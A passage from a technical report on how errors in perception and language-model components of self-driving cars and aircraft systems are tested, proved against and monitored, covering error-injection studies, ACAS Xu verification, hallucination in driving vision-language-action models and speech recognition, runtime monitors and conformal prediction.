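The errors have to occur in realistic patterns as well as at realistic rates. Real errors are more common at a distance and when one object partly hides another, and they tend to persist from one frame to the next. Suppose a detector working ten times a second misses a pedestrian in 10 per cent of frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing her in ten given frames in a row would be one in ten billion. If each miss has a 90 per cent chance of continuing into the next frame, the chance is about one in 26. A model that matched the average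 miss rate but treated each frame as independent would make a one-second blackout seem almost impossible.

Some of these models also can't produce phantoms because, as Nascimento and colleagues note, they calculate errors by altering objects that exist in the simulated scene. A model fitted to past data will contain only the kinds of error that somebody has already recorded, so it would be unlikely to produce an unusual phantom such as a giant fly.

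### Injecting errors at one intersection

Nascimento and colleagues specify errors by hand instead of fitting them to data. In their simulation, a self-driving car starts 250 metres from a junction without traffic lights. Five cars that have right of way approach on the cross street at up to 54 km/h. The self-driving car predicts when the junction will be empty, picks the nearest gap it can reach within the speed limit, and adjusts its speed to arrive in the middle of that gap. A separate module injects the errors into the object list before the planner receives it.

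The November 2026 version of the study reports 18,356 valid runs. Of these, 8,695 had no injected errors and 9,661 covered 200 test conditions, with about 50 runs each. The conditions varied the type of error, its size or target, its probability (from 1 to 50 per cent) and its persistence. In the intermittent conditions, the module made a random draw about 70 times a second to determine whether to inject the error. In the permanent conditions, it made one draw at the start, and the error then either lasted for the whole run or never occurred.

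About 1 in 100 runs without injected errors ended in a collision. The *odds* of a collision are the number of runs that had one divided by the number that didn't, and the *odds ratio* for each error type is its odds divided by the odds for runs without injected errors.

| Injected error | Odds ratio for a collision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection of one car | 5.20 | 3.91 to 6.88 |
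| Blind region 40 to 60 degrees wide | 4.92 | 3.69 to 6.54 |
| Angular drift of 5 to 25 degrees | 2.52 | 1.94 to 3.27 |
| Phantom car | 2.23 | 1.53 to 3.17 |
| Delay of 0.29 or 0.58 seconds | 1.81 | 1.11 to 2.81 |
| Linear drift | 1.46 | 0.68 to 2.74 |

The odds ratio for all types together was 3.09. It makes sense that hiding a car from the planner would do the most damage, since the planner may then choose a gap that isn't there.

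The averages conceal large differences within a type of error. The 0.58-second delay tripled the odds of a collision, while the 0.29-second delay had no detectable effect (an odds ratio of 0.65, well within chance). A crossing car travels twice as far during the longer delay, so the planner's gaps may have been wide enough only for the shorter one. Angular drift of 25 degrees to the right raised the odds sevenfold, but no drift to the left had a detectable effect. Hiding the first crossing car or adding a phantom based on it raised the odds sixfold, but doing the same with the third car cut them to about a quarter. Nascimento and colleagues attribute these differences to the layout and timing of this junction, so the ratios should not be assumed to hold at others.

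Some of the injected errors are also very large. Linear drift multiplies every crossing car's distance from the junction by the same random factor between 0 and 2, so a car 100 metres away can appear to be anywhere from 0 to 200 metres away. An angular drift of 25 degrees shifts the apparent position of an object 30 metres away by about 13 metres. A car with errors that large would probably fail its basic checks. Surprisingly, linear drift had no clear effect, but its confidence interval is wide enough to include a doubling of the odds.

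The perception module is also a stand-in. It takes the simulator's true positions, removes what the car couldn't see and adds some sensor noise, so the study shows what happens when an error reaches this planner, not how often a real network would make that error. The planner is deliberately simple too. The figure for phantom objects probably understates their harm on real roads, because the scenario as described has no vehicle behind the self-driving car, and being hit from behind was the main danger in the Cruise and Zoox braking cases. The collision count also excludes runs in which the car stopped and never found a gap.

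The study also measured the closest distance between the self-driving car and a crossing car, but the results are hard to accept. The distance averaged 8.62 metres without injected errors and 6.89 metres in the permanent conditions. The five injection probabilities average 18 per cent, so with equal numbers of runs at each, about 82 per cent of the permanent runs contained no injected error and should have averaged 8.62 metres. Even if the distance had been zero in every other run, the overall average would have been about 7.05 metres, which is above the reported 6.89. Something else must have differed between the two sets of runs, perhaps the timing of the software when the injection module was on.

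The collision results are more believable. At error probabilities of 1 and 5 per cent, the odds of a collision were indistinguishable from those without injected errors. They then rose steadily to 8.5 times as high at 50 per cent, as one would expect if the injected errors were responsible. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how often each error was actually active, which would help to show whether the errors caused the collisions.

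### Proving that an output cannot occur

Tests only sample a system's behaviour, however many are run, while *formal verification* proves a statement about every input in a range. Researchers have tried it most often on ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. An early version of ACAS Xu compressed its score tables into 45 small neural networks. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and returns a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

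In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved several statements about these networks. One was that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score when the other aircraft is almost directly ahead, within a stated range of distances, and flying towards this one. The proof covers every combination of inputs in those ranges, far too many to test one by one.

The method relies on the simplicity of the network's parts. Each unit adds up its inputs with fixed weights and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Knowing which units output zero reduces the whole network to linear equations, which are easy to solve. For example, a network might have a single input *x*, between 0 and 2, and the output [*x*] − [*x* − 1], where [*x*] means "*x* if positive, otherwise zero". The claim to prove is that the output is never negative.

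- Looking at the two terms separately, the first lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the output could be anywhere from −1 to 2. This proves nothing.
- If *x* is at most 1, the second term is zero and the output is *x*, which is not negative.
- If *x* is more than 1, the output is *x* − (*x* − 1), which is always 1. The two cases cover every input, so the claim holds.

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 such units and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, too many to check one by one. Reluplex splits a unit into its two cases only when it can't settle the question otherwise. If it finds an input that breaks the claim, it returns that input for engineers to examine. Some proofs took Reluplex many hours. Later tools, such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN, are much faster and can handle far larger networks. The ACAS Xu networks have become a standard benchmark for these tools.

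These proofs cover one output at one moment, so they don't establish that two aircraft following the advisories will miss each other. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022), Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to each advisory and another aircraft that flies straight, and they still found encounters that ended in a collision. The networks were a research prototype, so the result isn't evidence about any system in service, but it shows that proving properties of single outputs may establish little about how an encounter ends. The proofs also assume that the five inputs are correct. If the inputs described an aircraft that wasn't there, like the ones that crews approaching Washington were warned about in 2025, a verified network would still issue an advisory to turn away from it.

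Camera images are harder for two reasons. First, a two-megapixel colour image is a list of six million numbers instead of five, though faster tools and computers may reduce that problem. Second, engineers have no precise statement to prove. They can define "almost directly ahead" as a range of angles, but nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values contain a pedestrian, which is why the task needs a trained network.

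Researchers therefore prove something weaker, called *local robustness*. They take one photograph that a person has labelled as a pedestrian, allow every pixel to become slightly lighter or darker, and prove that the network's answer stays the same for every image in that range. The proof doesn't cover the same pedestrian in a different coat, and it may not cover her one step to the left, because moving her changes the pixels along her outline by much more than the proof allows.

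Proof is more practical later in the processing chain, where the inputs are positions and speeds again. Engineers could prove, for example, that a planner never chooses a path through an object on its list. Such a proof would be useful, but its value depends on the list being correct and on engineers choosing the right rule to prove. In Tempe, the software delayed braking for a second because Uber had designed it to, so a proof that it followed its design would not have prevented the delay.

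## Testing language-model drivers and cockpit assistants for invented content

A vision-language-action model gives testers a written rationale to check with each path it plans, which most end-to-end networks don't provide. The rationale helps testers only if it describes the real scene and has some influence on the path, and recent tests cast doubt on both.

### From images to a sentence and a path

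Much of this research uses NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, because anyone can download and run them. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the company's account of an early version, describes three steps:

1. An image encoder converts two seconds of camera footage into tokens, the units that a language model processes. The car's recent motion goes in as well.
2. A language model writes the rationale one token at a time, for example that the car should slow down because a pedestrian is stepping out from behind a van.
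3. A path decoder starts from random values for acceleration and curvature and refines them in five steps into a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

The cycle takes 99 milliseconds, 70 of which are spent writing the rationale. The path decoder uses the images and the car's motion as well as the rationale, so it can produce a path only loosely related to the text.

Such a model can describe something in its rationale that isn't there, answer from patterns in language without using the image, or produce a path that differs from the action it states. NVIDIA trained the model on 700,000 video clips with rationales, most of them written by other AI models. It acknowledges that learning to imitate such text does not force the model to cite causes that are actually in the scene.

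### Objects that exist only in the text

*Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) defines two measures of error in descriptions of driving scenes. The *hallucination rate* is the share of object classes mentioned in a description that are absent from the scene, averaged over all images. The *critical omission rate* is the share of images whose description leaves out at least one safety-critical class that is present.

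Suppose a street contains a van and a pedestrian. The description "a van, a pedestrian and a cyclist" has a hallucination rate of one third and no critical omission. The description "a van" has a hallucination rate of zero, but it leaves out the person who may step into the road. Writing less lowers the hallucination rate but can increase critical omissions, much as reducing a detector's phantoms can make it miss more real objects.

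*VLADriveBench* measured how often models invented content in a driving simulator. In scenes with a pedestrian, a model called ORION invented objects in 60 to 72 per cent of its outputs, against 3 to 21 per cent for two Alpamayo models. Of the three, only ORION had trained on images from that simulator, so unfamiliar images don't explain its higher rate.

Some of this invented content affected the driving. On an empty suburban road, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote about speed bumps and animals that did not exist, got stuck, and failed to finish the route in all four trials. When the researchers replaced its rationale with an instruction to accelerate, it finished every time. The invented obstacles were hallucinations in the narrow sense, and their effect resembled phantom braking.

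Alpamayo 1.5 also made errors in scenes reconstructed from real drives, which should suit it better. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) judged 150 of its rationales by hand and found 50 unreliable. Of those, 43 contained a claim about the scene that the images did not support. At least one of these claims misplaced a real vehicle rather than inventing one. The rationale was to keep distance from a vehicle ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. Rationales for keeping in lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, compared with 16 of 42 for changing lanes. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so the overall error rate doesn't apply to ordinary driving.

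### Answers that do not depend on the image

A model can also give a correct answer without using the picture. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduces DriveBench, a test of how often this happens. It has 19,200 images and 20,498 question-answer pairs about what other road users are doing, what they will do next and how the car should respond. Twelve models answered under 17 conditions: clean images, images degraded in 15 ways, such as by fog, motion blur or a failed camera, and black images that left only the text of the question.

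The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about how objects were moving. Random guessing would score about 33 per cent, and people scored 93.3 per cent with clean images.

| Model | Clean image (%) | Black image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 60.0 | 23.5 |

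GPT-4o and the larger Qwen2-VL looked equally good with clean images. With black images, GPT-4o's score did not drop, but Qwen2-VL's fell by 36.5 points to below the level of random guessing. This is possibly because Qwen2-VL often declined to answer, which is the right response to a black image.

Many questions contained clues to the answer. They identified the camera showing an object and the object's position in the image, from which a model could guess its likely movement. In the dataset that DriveBench drew on, "going straight" was also the right answer to 78.6 per cent of the questions about the car's own movement. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers to reduce this effect.

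Tests with damaged images gave similar results. On questions about the car's own behaviour, people's scores fell from 69.5 to 54.1 out of 100, while GPT-4o's fell only from 45.4 to 44.3. GPT-4o's small drop probably reflects how little it used the images rather than robustness, since it scored 50.0 with no image at all. Several models became more likely to reply that they couldn't tell when the question mentioned the damage, but they seldom did so unprompted.

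These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. The blank-image test is still useful, and anyone can apply it to a new model. If a model hypothetically answered 60 per cent of questions correctly with the image and 55 per cent without it, only 5 percentage points of its score would depend on the image.

Those 5 points are a net figure. Out of 100 questions, the image might have corrected 20 answers and made 15 correct ones wrong, so testers should compare the two runs question by question. They also need enough questions, because a 5-point gap could easily arise by chance with 200 questions but probably not with 2,000.

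A blank image is an extreme case, and a model might handle it differently from a normal scene. *DO-Bench* (2026) instead removes an expected object from a scene, then asks whether the object is there. It also asks about an object that is present but unusual for the setting. A model that relies on what usually appears in a setting will tend to get both wrong.

Newer driving models did well on one test of this kind. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited camera images to remove objects that a model's rationale had cited as important. When Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo 1.5 and AutoVLA ran again on the edited images, their rationales consistently stopped mentioning the removed objects. This is encouraging, though it doesn't rule out other kinds of invented content.

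A model's planned path can depend on learned habit even when its description of the scene doesn't. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, removed one input at a time from Alpamayo 1.5. Removing the record of the car's recent motion changed the planned travel distance about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. The model seems to have learned that a car usually keeps going at about its current speed, an assumption that fails when something is in the way. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) gave GPT-4o false information in its text input. GPT-4o described the scene correctly but planned a path that fitted the false information.

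### When the stated reason and the path disagree

Estimates of how often Alpamayo 1.5 contradicts its own rationale vary widely. Yu and colleagues compared the text with the path by hand for the 100 reliable rationales in their sample and found 26 mismatches. Manalu and colleagues looked only at rationales that called for a move to the left or right, and found that the path ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 scenes (46%).

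The second figure probably overstates the problem. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the path ended, which can give the wrong answer when the road bends. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the rationale was to nudge left around a bin while the road curved right. The path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading, but the car had moved left within its lane, as stated. AutoVLA passed the same endpoint test in 187 of 202 scenes. Its left and right paths typically ended about 7 metres apart, so most were probably full turns, for which a bend is less likely to affect the result.

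Mismatches matter for safety. In Yu and colleagues' sample, 7 of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched.

Agreement doesn't prove that the text influenced the path, because both could follow from the same images and route instructions. Testers can check by changing only the text. When Manalu and colleagues gave AutoVLA a rationale with a different decision, its path moved an average of 0.20 metres more than it did for a harmless rewording. Deleting the text moved it by 0.45 metres. AutoVLA's path therefore depended more on having some text than on what the text meant.

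ORION's stated changes of speed usually matched its actual ones, but *VLADriveBench* found that replacing the model's rationale with the word "depicts", repeated many times, shortened its planned travel by 0.85 metres. A genuine rationale for braking shortened it by only 0.44 metres.

The evidence on Alpamayo 1.5 is mixed. *VLADriveBench* concludes that its text strongly affects its driving, while the other two groups found a weak link:

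- Manalu and colleagues changed the decision in the text, which moved the path by 0.64 metres, about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras.
- Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped vehicle sideways in a simulated lane. The share of rationales calling for a stop rose from 10 to 99 per cent, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.
- *VLADriveBench* inserted text about a car ahead on an empty road. A single plan became 0.39 metres shorter over two seconds, but after 5.9 seconds of driving with that text at every step, the car was 20 metres behind where it would have been.

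These results are compatible if the text slightly affects each plan and the effects build up over time. Each new plan starts from a slightly lower speed, and the model tends to keep to its recent speed. *VLADriveBench* treats its figures as upper limits because the simulator's unfamiliar images may have made the model rely more on text.

Cercola and colleagues placed stationary obstacles in Alpamayo 1.5's lane in simulation, and 58.1 per cent of its planned paths ran into them. The model's internal image data clearly registered the obstacles, and its rationales often named them. In another test, a car ahead stopped in 24 scenes where Alpamayo 1.5 had to brake to avoid it. In 13 of them, the model slowed down but still hit the car. Where the rationale correctly named the obstacle, the failure was a planning error, and checking the text alone would not have revealed it.

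### Radio transcripts and advice to pilots

Language models in aviation could make similar errors about what a controller said or which runway is in use. Developers usually score speech recognition by *word error rate*, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken. *ATCCaps* (2026), a collection of air traffic radio recordings, reports a rate of 14.85 per cent for a version of OpenAI's Whisper adapted to such speech, and 20.02 per cent on a second collection. The remaining errors often involved long call signs, place names and dense radio phrases.

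Word error rate is a poor measure of danger because it counts all errors equally. In the instruction "turn left heading two seven zero, descend four thousand feet", dropping "feet" and changing "four" to "five" each count as one error in ten words, but the second puts the aircraft 1,000 feet from where the controller wants it. If 15 per cent of words were wrong independently of one another, only about one in five ten-word instructions would be entirely right. Real errors cluster in poor recordings, so the true share of correct instructions is probably higher.

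The measure also mixes misheard words with invented ones. Recordings without speech isolate the inventions, because any text is then made up. The available results come from ordinary noise and music, not aircraft radio, and they vary enormously:

- An earlier study cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) found that the large version of Whisper wrote text for 40.3 per cent of such recordings.
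- *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) puts the figure for the same version at 63 to 95 per cent, depending on the collection of sounds.
- *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports 25 to 36 per cent for four other recognisers, and 4.5 per cent for one trained to recognise when a signal is unclear.

Invented text is much rarer when people are speaking. Another study cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* found unsupported content in about 1 per cent of Whisper's transcripts, more often in recordings with long pauses. None of these rates can replace a test on radio, where static and silence are common, so developers should test their recognisers on real radio channels during stretches when nobody is speaking.

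*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) argues that a plausible sentence written over silence is worse than an error message, because later software can't tell it from a real one. A pilot reading a screen has the same problem. A garbled transcript prompts the crew to ask again, but a clean "descend five thousand feet" does not. Software can reject a runway that the airport doesn't have or a descent to an altitude above the aircraft, but it can't catch 5,000 feet in place of 4,000 if both are possible, or runway 27 right in place of 27 left if the airport has both. The crew's own hearing and the controller's check of their readback are therefore better safeguards than any plausibility test.

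Decision aids for crews are at an earlier stage. Ryan describes FOR-DEC AI, software that organises operational information, compares options and points out uncertainty. It was a finalist in a contest at EASA's September 2026 conference. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, says that the pilot still makes the decisions and that crews can trace the software's reasoning. Ryan's article gives no error rate. The driving studies also suggest caution about traceable reasoning, because a readable explanation may have had little effect on the recommendation. Testers could adapt the blank-image test to the cockpit by withholding the weather report and asking for the surface wind, since any figure in the reply would be invented.

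### The incident record

The official findings and recall reports on the Tesla, Uber, Cruise, Zoox, Waymo and Amazon incidents described earlier do not list a vision-language-action model, or any other language model, as a cause. This is weak evidence that such models are safe, because many of the incidents happened before developers had them, and recall reports rarely specify what kind of network was running. NVIDIA has tested Alpamayo-R1 on city streets and says the car needed no human intervention, but doesn't say how far the car drove.

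If a vehicle driven by such a model crashes, the model's written rationale will not be enough to explain the decision, though investigators may be tempted to rely on it. A log entry such as "slow down for the pedestrian" would show that the text mentioned her, but not that she affected the planned path. To find out what caused the decision, investigators would have to rerun the model with altered inputs, as with any end-to-end network.

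### What the remedies can catch

A *grounding check* compares the objects in the text with the image or with a separate detector's list. It could catch an invented speed bump, but it can also wrongly flag phrases that mention an object without claiming it is there, such as "no pedestrians on the crossing". Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, tested detectors on descriptions of everyday photographs and found that they wrongly flagged between 14 and 80 per cent of such phrases. Extra training largely fixed the problem for one older model but worked less well for four newer ones.

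Comparing the text with the path catches a different error. Yu and colleagues tried several automatic checks on their 100 reliable rationales, including these three:

| Check | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules that match phrases to movements | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, given the raw path | 18 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, also given the path's position in the lane | 21 | 4 |

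Lane information improved the check by letting it distinguish following a bend from changing lanes. But even 4 false alarms in 74 would mean one about every two seconds for a model that plans ten times a second, if ordinary driving produced the same rate. Yu and colleagues also have no timing for Opus 5.5, so it's unclear whether the best check could run fast enough to use in a moving car.

A car's path can match its written reasoning even when that reasoning contains invented content. A car that describes a nonexistent speed bump and then slows down for it passes a check that only compares the two. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) makes the related argument that agreement between reasoning and action is necessary but not sufficient, and tests each step from observation to action.

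Developers can also reward agreement between a model's text and its path during training. When NVIDIA rewarded a small version of Alpamayo-R1 only for good rationales, its consistency score fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for consistency raised the score to 0.85. The real improvement may be smaller, because NVIDIA measured consistency with phrase-matching rules. Yu and colleagues' rule-based check, which uses the same vocabulary of movements, missed 17 of 26 mismatches.

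Cercola and colleagues tried a more direct remedy, adding a penalty that pushed Alpamayo 1.5's path away from obstacles while the decoder was refining it. When given each obstacle's exact position, the method cut the share of paths that hit an obstacle from 58.1 to 14.5 per cent, without retraining. It worked nearly as well at new simulated sites using positions estimated from the model's own image data, but recognising hazards reliably in unfamiliar surroundings remains unsolved.

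The strongest protection is to keep the language model out of direct control. *NaviDriveVLM* (2026) uses a large model for high-level guidance and a small, separate planner for the path. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) notes that other designs pair a language model with a conventional driving system. According to *Commit2Drive* (2026), guaranteed limits on what a car does still come mainly from rules outside the model.

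Separation can make the driving worse, because the rationale can improve it. In 75 difficult simulated scenes, Alpamayo-R1 left the road in 11 per cent of cases, against 17 per cent for a version without rationales. Separation also achieves little if the planner simply follows the text. The planner needs its own list of obstacles, and the language model should be able to add caution but never to remove an object from that list. An invented animal could still make the car brake unnecessarily, so the planner also needs a limit on how hard it brakes in response to text alone.

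## Detecting errors while the vehicle is moving

A *runtime monitor* is software that checks, during operation, whether another component's output can be trusted. Before release, testers can compare a detector's output with labels that people have added by hand. A monitor in a moving vehicle has no such labels, so it has to look for signs of error in other evidence, such as data from a second sensor or the last few seconds of output.

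Boeing's TaxiNet, an experimental neural network, is a good component to practise error detection on because its output is simple. It uses images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft to estimate how far the aircraft is to the side of the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. A conventional controller steers by these estimates, so a large enough error would take the aircraft off the pavement.

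In *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), Cofer, Amundson and colleagues combined TaxiNet with several different monitors and a design that limits what the aircraft can do. Their demonstration system stayed safe despite defects in the network. The result is encouraging, but we can't estimate from a demonstration how often the monitors would miss an error in service.

### Comparing the output with other evidence

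A monitor for TaxiNet could get a second estimate of the aircraft's sideways position from satellite navigation and a surveyed map. The two estimates will never agree exactly, so engineers must decide how large a difference should raise an alarm.

Suppose the camera estimate has a typical error (one standard deviation) of 0.5 metres and the satellite estimate 1.5 metres. If the errors are independent, the typical difference between the estimates is √(0.5² + 1.5²), or about 1.6 metres. With bell-curve errors and ten comparisons a second, an alarm set at 4.7 metres would go off falsely about once every 37 seconds. Raising the threshold to 6.3 metres cuts that to about once every 26 minutes, but the monitor will usually miss a 5-metre error. A more precise second source would allow fewer false alarms and fewer missed errors.

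In cars, comparing sensors works best against errors that affect only one kind of sensor. Lidar, for example, can rule out a shadow that a camera-based detector mistakes for an object. Thick smoke can blind cameras and lidar together, though radar usually penetrates it. Small timing differences between sensors can also look like disagreement, because two cars approaching each other, each at 50 km/h, get 2.8 metres closer in a tenth of a second. A disagreement doesn't show which sensor is wrong. In the Cruise bus crash, according to IEEE Spectrum, the software rejected correct lidar data.

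Checking whether readings are consistent over time and physically plausible doesn't require a second sensor. An aircraft taxiing at 10 metres per second with its nose 5 degrees off the line moves sideways at 10 × sin 5°, or 0.87 metres per second, which is about 9 centimetres between frames at ten frames a second. If TaxiNet's sideways estimate jumps by 2 metres in one frame, that indicates an error. A similar rule would have exposed the false altimeter reading on the Turkish Airlines flight. In Tempe, Uber's software had changed its classification of Herzberg twice by 4.2 seconds before impact. A monitor could have treated those changes as a warning, although they may be too common in ordinary traffic for this to be practical.

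These checks miss steady errors. If TaxiNet has followed a seam in the concrete 2 metres from the centre line since the first image, its output will be smooth and physically possible. The checks can also reject a correct measurement because it is unusual. A rule that vehicles move in the direction they point would have rejected correct measurements of the towed pickup in Phoenix.

### Uncertainty and unfamiliar images

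Most detectors give each detected object a score between 0 and 1. Engineers can *calibrate* these scores on labelled data so that about 90 per cent of the objects scored 0.9 are real. The monitor can then flag low scores, which catches many blurred, distant or half-hidden objects. But networks often give high scores to wrong answers when an image is unlike their training data, and calibration on familiar images doesn't correct that.

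An *ensemble* is a set of networks trained for the same task from different random starting points. The networks learn to give similar outputs on images like those in training, but training doesn't make their outputs match on other images, so disagreement suggests an unfamiliar scene. A monitor would raise no alarm if five versions of TaxiNet all put the aircraft between 0.1 and 0.3 metres left of the line, but it would raise one if their estimates ranged from 2 metres left to 1 metre right.

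Running five networks takes about five times as much computing as running one, and the networks usually share their training data. If every training image showed a dry runway, all five might mistake the same wet streak for the centre line.

A monitor can also examine the input directly. This is fairly simple for the Airbus helicopter weight estimator, which has a permitted range for each of its 14 flight parameters. However, 14 acceptable values can still form a combination that nobody has tested. An image has millions of values, so engineers often train a second network to learn what ordinary images look like. One common design compresses each image into a much shorter list of numbers and rebuilds it. The network should rebuild familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy raises an alarm.

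Detectors meant to flag unfamiliar images can miss them. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues tested models that estimate how probable an image is. Models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than the kind of photographs they were trained on.

Unfamiliarity is also only loosely related to error. A detector may correctly identify a purple bus but miss an ordinary pedestrian on an ordinary street.

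### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses a network's past errors to put a margin around each new output, with a stated chance that the margin contains the truth. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) applied it to cameras that help an aircraft land, in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*. A simple version for runway detection works like this:

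1. Collect *n* calibration images that the network has not trained on, and mark the true runway in each.
2. For each image, record how many pixels the predicted box would have to grow on every side to contain the whole runway.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate α. Sort the *n* results from smallest to largest and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it *q*.
4. In flight, enlarge every predicted box by *q* pixels on each side.

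The method guarantees that the enlarged box contains the whole runway with a probability of at least 1 − α. With 999 calibration images and an error rate α of 5 per cent, *q* is the 950th smallest result. A new image brings the total to 1,000, and its result is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 950.

The guarantee holds for any network, however opaque. But it requires the new image and the calibration images to be *exchangeable*, which means every order of the 1,000 images is equally likely. Images drawn at random from the same source meet this condition. An airport missing from the calibration set, a dirty lens or the first snow of winter can violate it, and the 95 per cent figure no longer applies. Conformal prediction therefore needs a separate check for unfamiliar inputs.

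The 95 per cent is also an average across conditions, but a pilot landing in fog needs to know the rate for fog. If a tenth of the images showed fog, the box could contain the runway in only 60 per cent of those and 98.9 per cent of the rest, and the guarantee would still hold.

An error rate of 5 per cent is far too high for an aircraft that relies on the box alone, and the size of the calibration set limits how far engineers can lower it. An error rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 calibration images, because with fewer images the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list. Lowering the error rate also widens the margins. At a distance of 3 kilometres, a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels shows a 45-metre-wide runway as 30 pixels wide, so a margin of 12 pixels adds 18 metres on each side.

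The method also can't help when the detector misses the runway altogether, since there is no box to enlarge. Nor does it help when the detector mistakes a motorway for a runway, because the larger box still marks the wrong object.

### The cost of waiting for confirmation

The simplest defence against phantoms is to wait and see whether an object still appears in the next few frames. How well this works depends on how long phantoms last.

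Suppose a detector runs at 10 frames a second, and each frame has a 1-in-100,000 chance of starting a phantom. An hour has 36,000 frames, so phantoms start 0.36 times an hour on average, or about once every 2 hours 47 minutes. The table shows how often one lasts long enough for the car to act on it.

| Consecutive frames required | Added delay | Phantoms per hour, if frames are independent | Phantoms per hour, if each false frame repeats with probability 0.9 |
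|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.2 s | About one in 3 million years | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.9 s | Practically none | 0.14 |
| 23 | 2.2 s | Practically none | 0.035 |

Requiring an object to appear in three frames eliminates practically all phantom detections if errors are independent between frames. If errors persist from one frame to the next, the same rule removes only 19 per cent of phantoms, and a tenfold reduction requires 23 frames. Persistent errors are probably more realistic, because a shadow that causes a false detection in one frame will look almost the same a tenth of a second later.

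The delay applies to real objects too. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h can brake at 7 m/s² and has just enough room to stop for a pedestrian. It will hit her at about 22 km/h if it brakes 0.2 seconds late, and at full speed if it brakes 2.2 seconds late.

Missed detections make the wait longer. If the detector has an independent 90 per cent chance of finding her in each frame, it needs an average of 3.7 frames to find her three times in a row, compared with 1.1 to find her once. Requiring three detections in a row therefore adds an average delay of 0.26 seconds.

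A fixed wait is therefore a crude rule, as Uber's one-second action suppression showed. Waiting adds little risk when an object is far away. The same car has about 6 seconds before it must brake for a stationary object 100 metres ahead, so it can collect dozens of frames first. It may have to act on the first frame if a pedestrian steps out from behind a van.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even if a monitor scores well in tests, nearly all of its alarms on the road can be false because real objects vastly outnumber phantoms.

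Some phantoms are projected images that a camera-based system mistakes for real objects. *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, describes a detector for such images that combines several small networks, each for a different aspect of an object's appearance, such as its surface or the light on it. The detector caught 97.6 per cent of phantoms and mislabelled 2 per cent of real objects as phantoms. In a test with equal numbers of each, about 98 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

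If one detection in 10,000 on the road is a phantom, the monitor will almost certainly catch it, but it will also flag 2 per cent of the other 9,999, which is about 200 real objects. Only about one alarm in 200 will be correct. If the car ignored every flagged object, it would disregard about 200 real objects to avoid reacting to one phantom.

For half the alarms to be correct, the monitor would have to mislabel only about one real object in 10,000, around 200 times fewer than it does. The car could instead act only when two equally good monitors both raised an alarm. If their errors were independent, about 19 per cent of these joint alarms would be correct, rising to about 92 per cent with three monitors. But monitors that examine the same image will often make the same mistake, so the real improvement would be smaller.

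The one-in-10,000 rate is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If one detection in ten were a phantom, 84 per cent of a single monitor's alarms would be correct. To choose a threshold, developers need to know how common phantoms are on real roads, which they can't learn from a test set with equal numbers of phantoms and real objects.

### Tesla's low-visibility monitor

The largest public investigation of a runtime monitor concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). When Tesla began switching to cameras alone in 2021, it introduced a *degradation detection system*, which is supposed to warn the driver when conditions such as glare, fog or dust have impaired the cameras.

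NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall (Malay Mail, *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes*, 2026).

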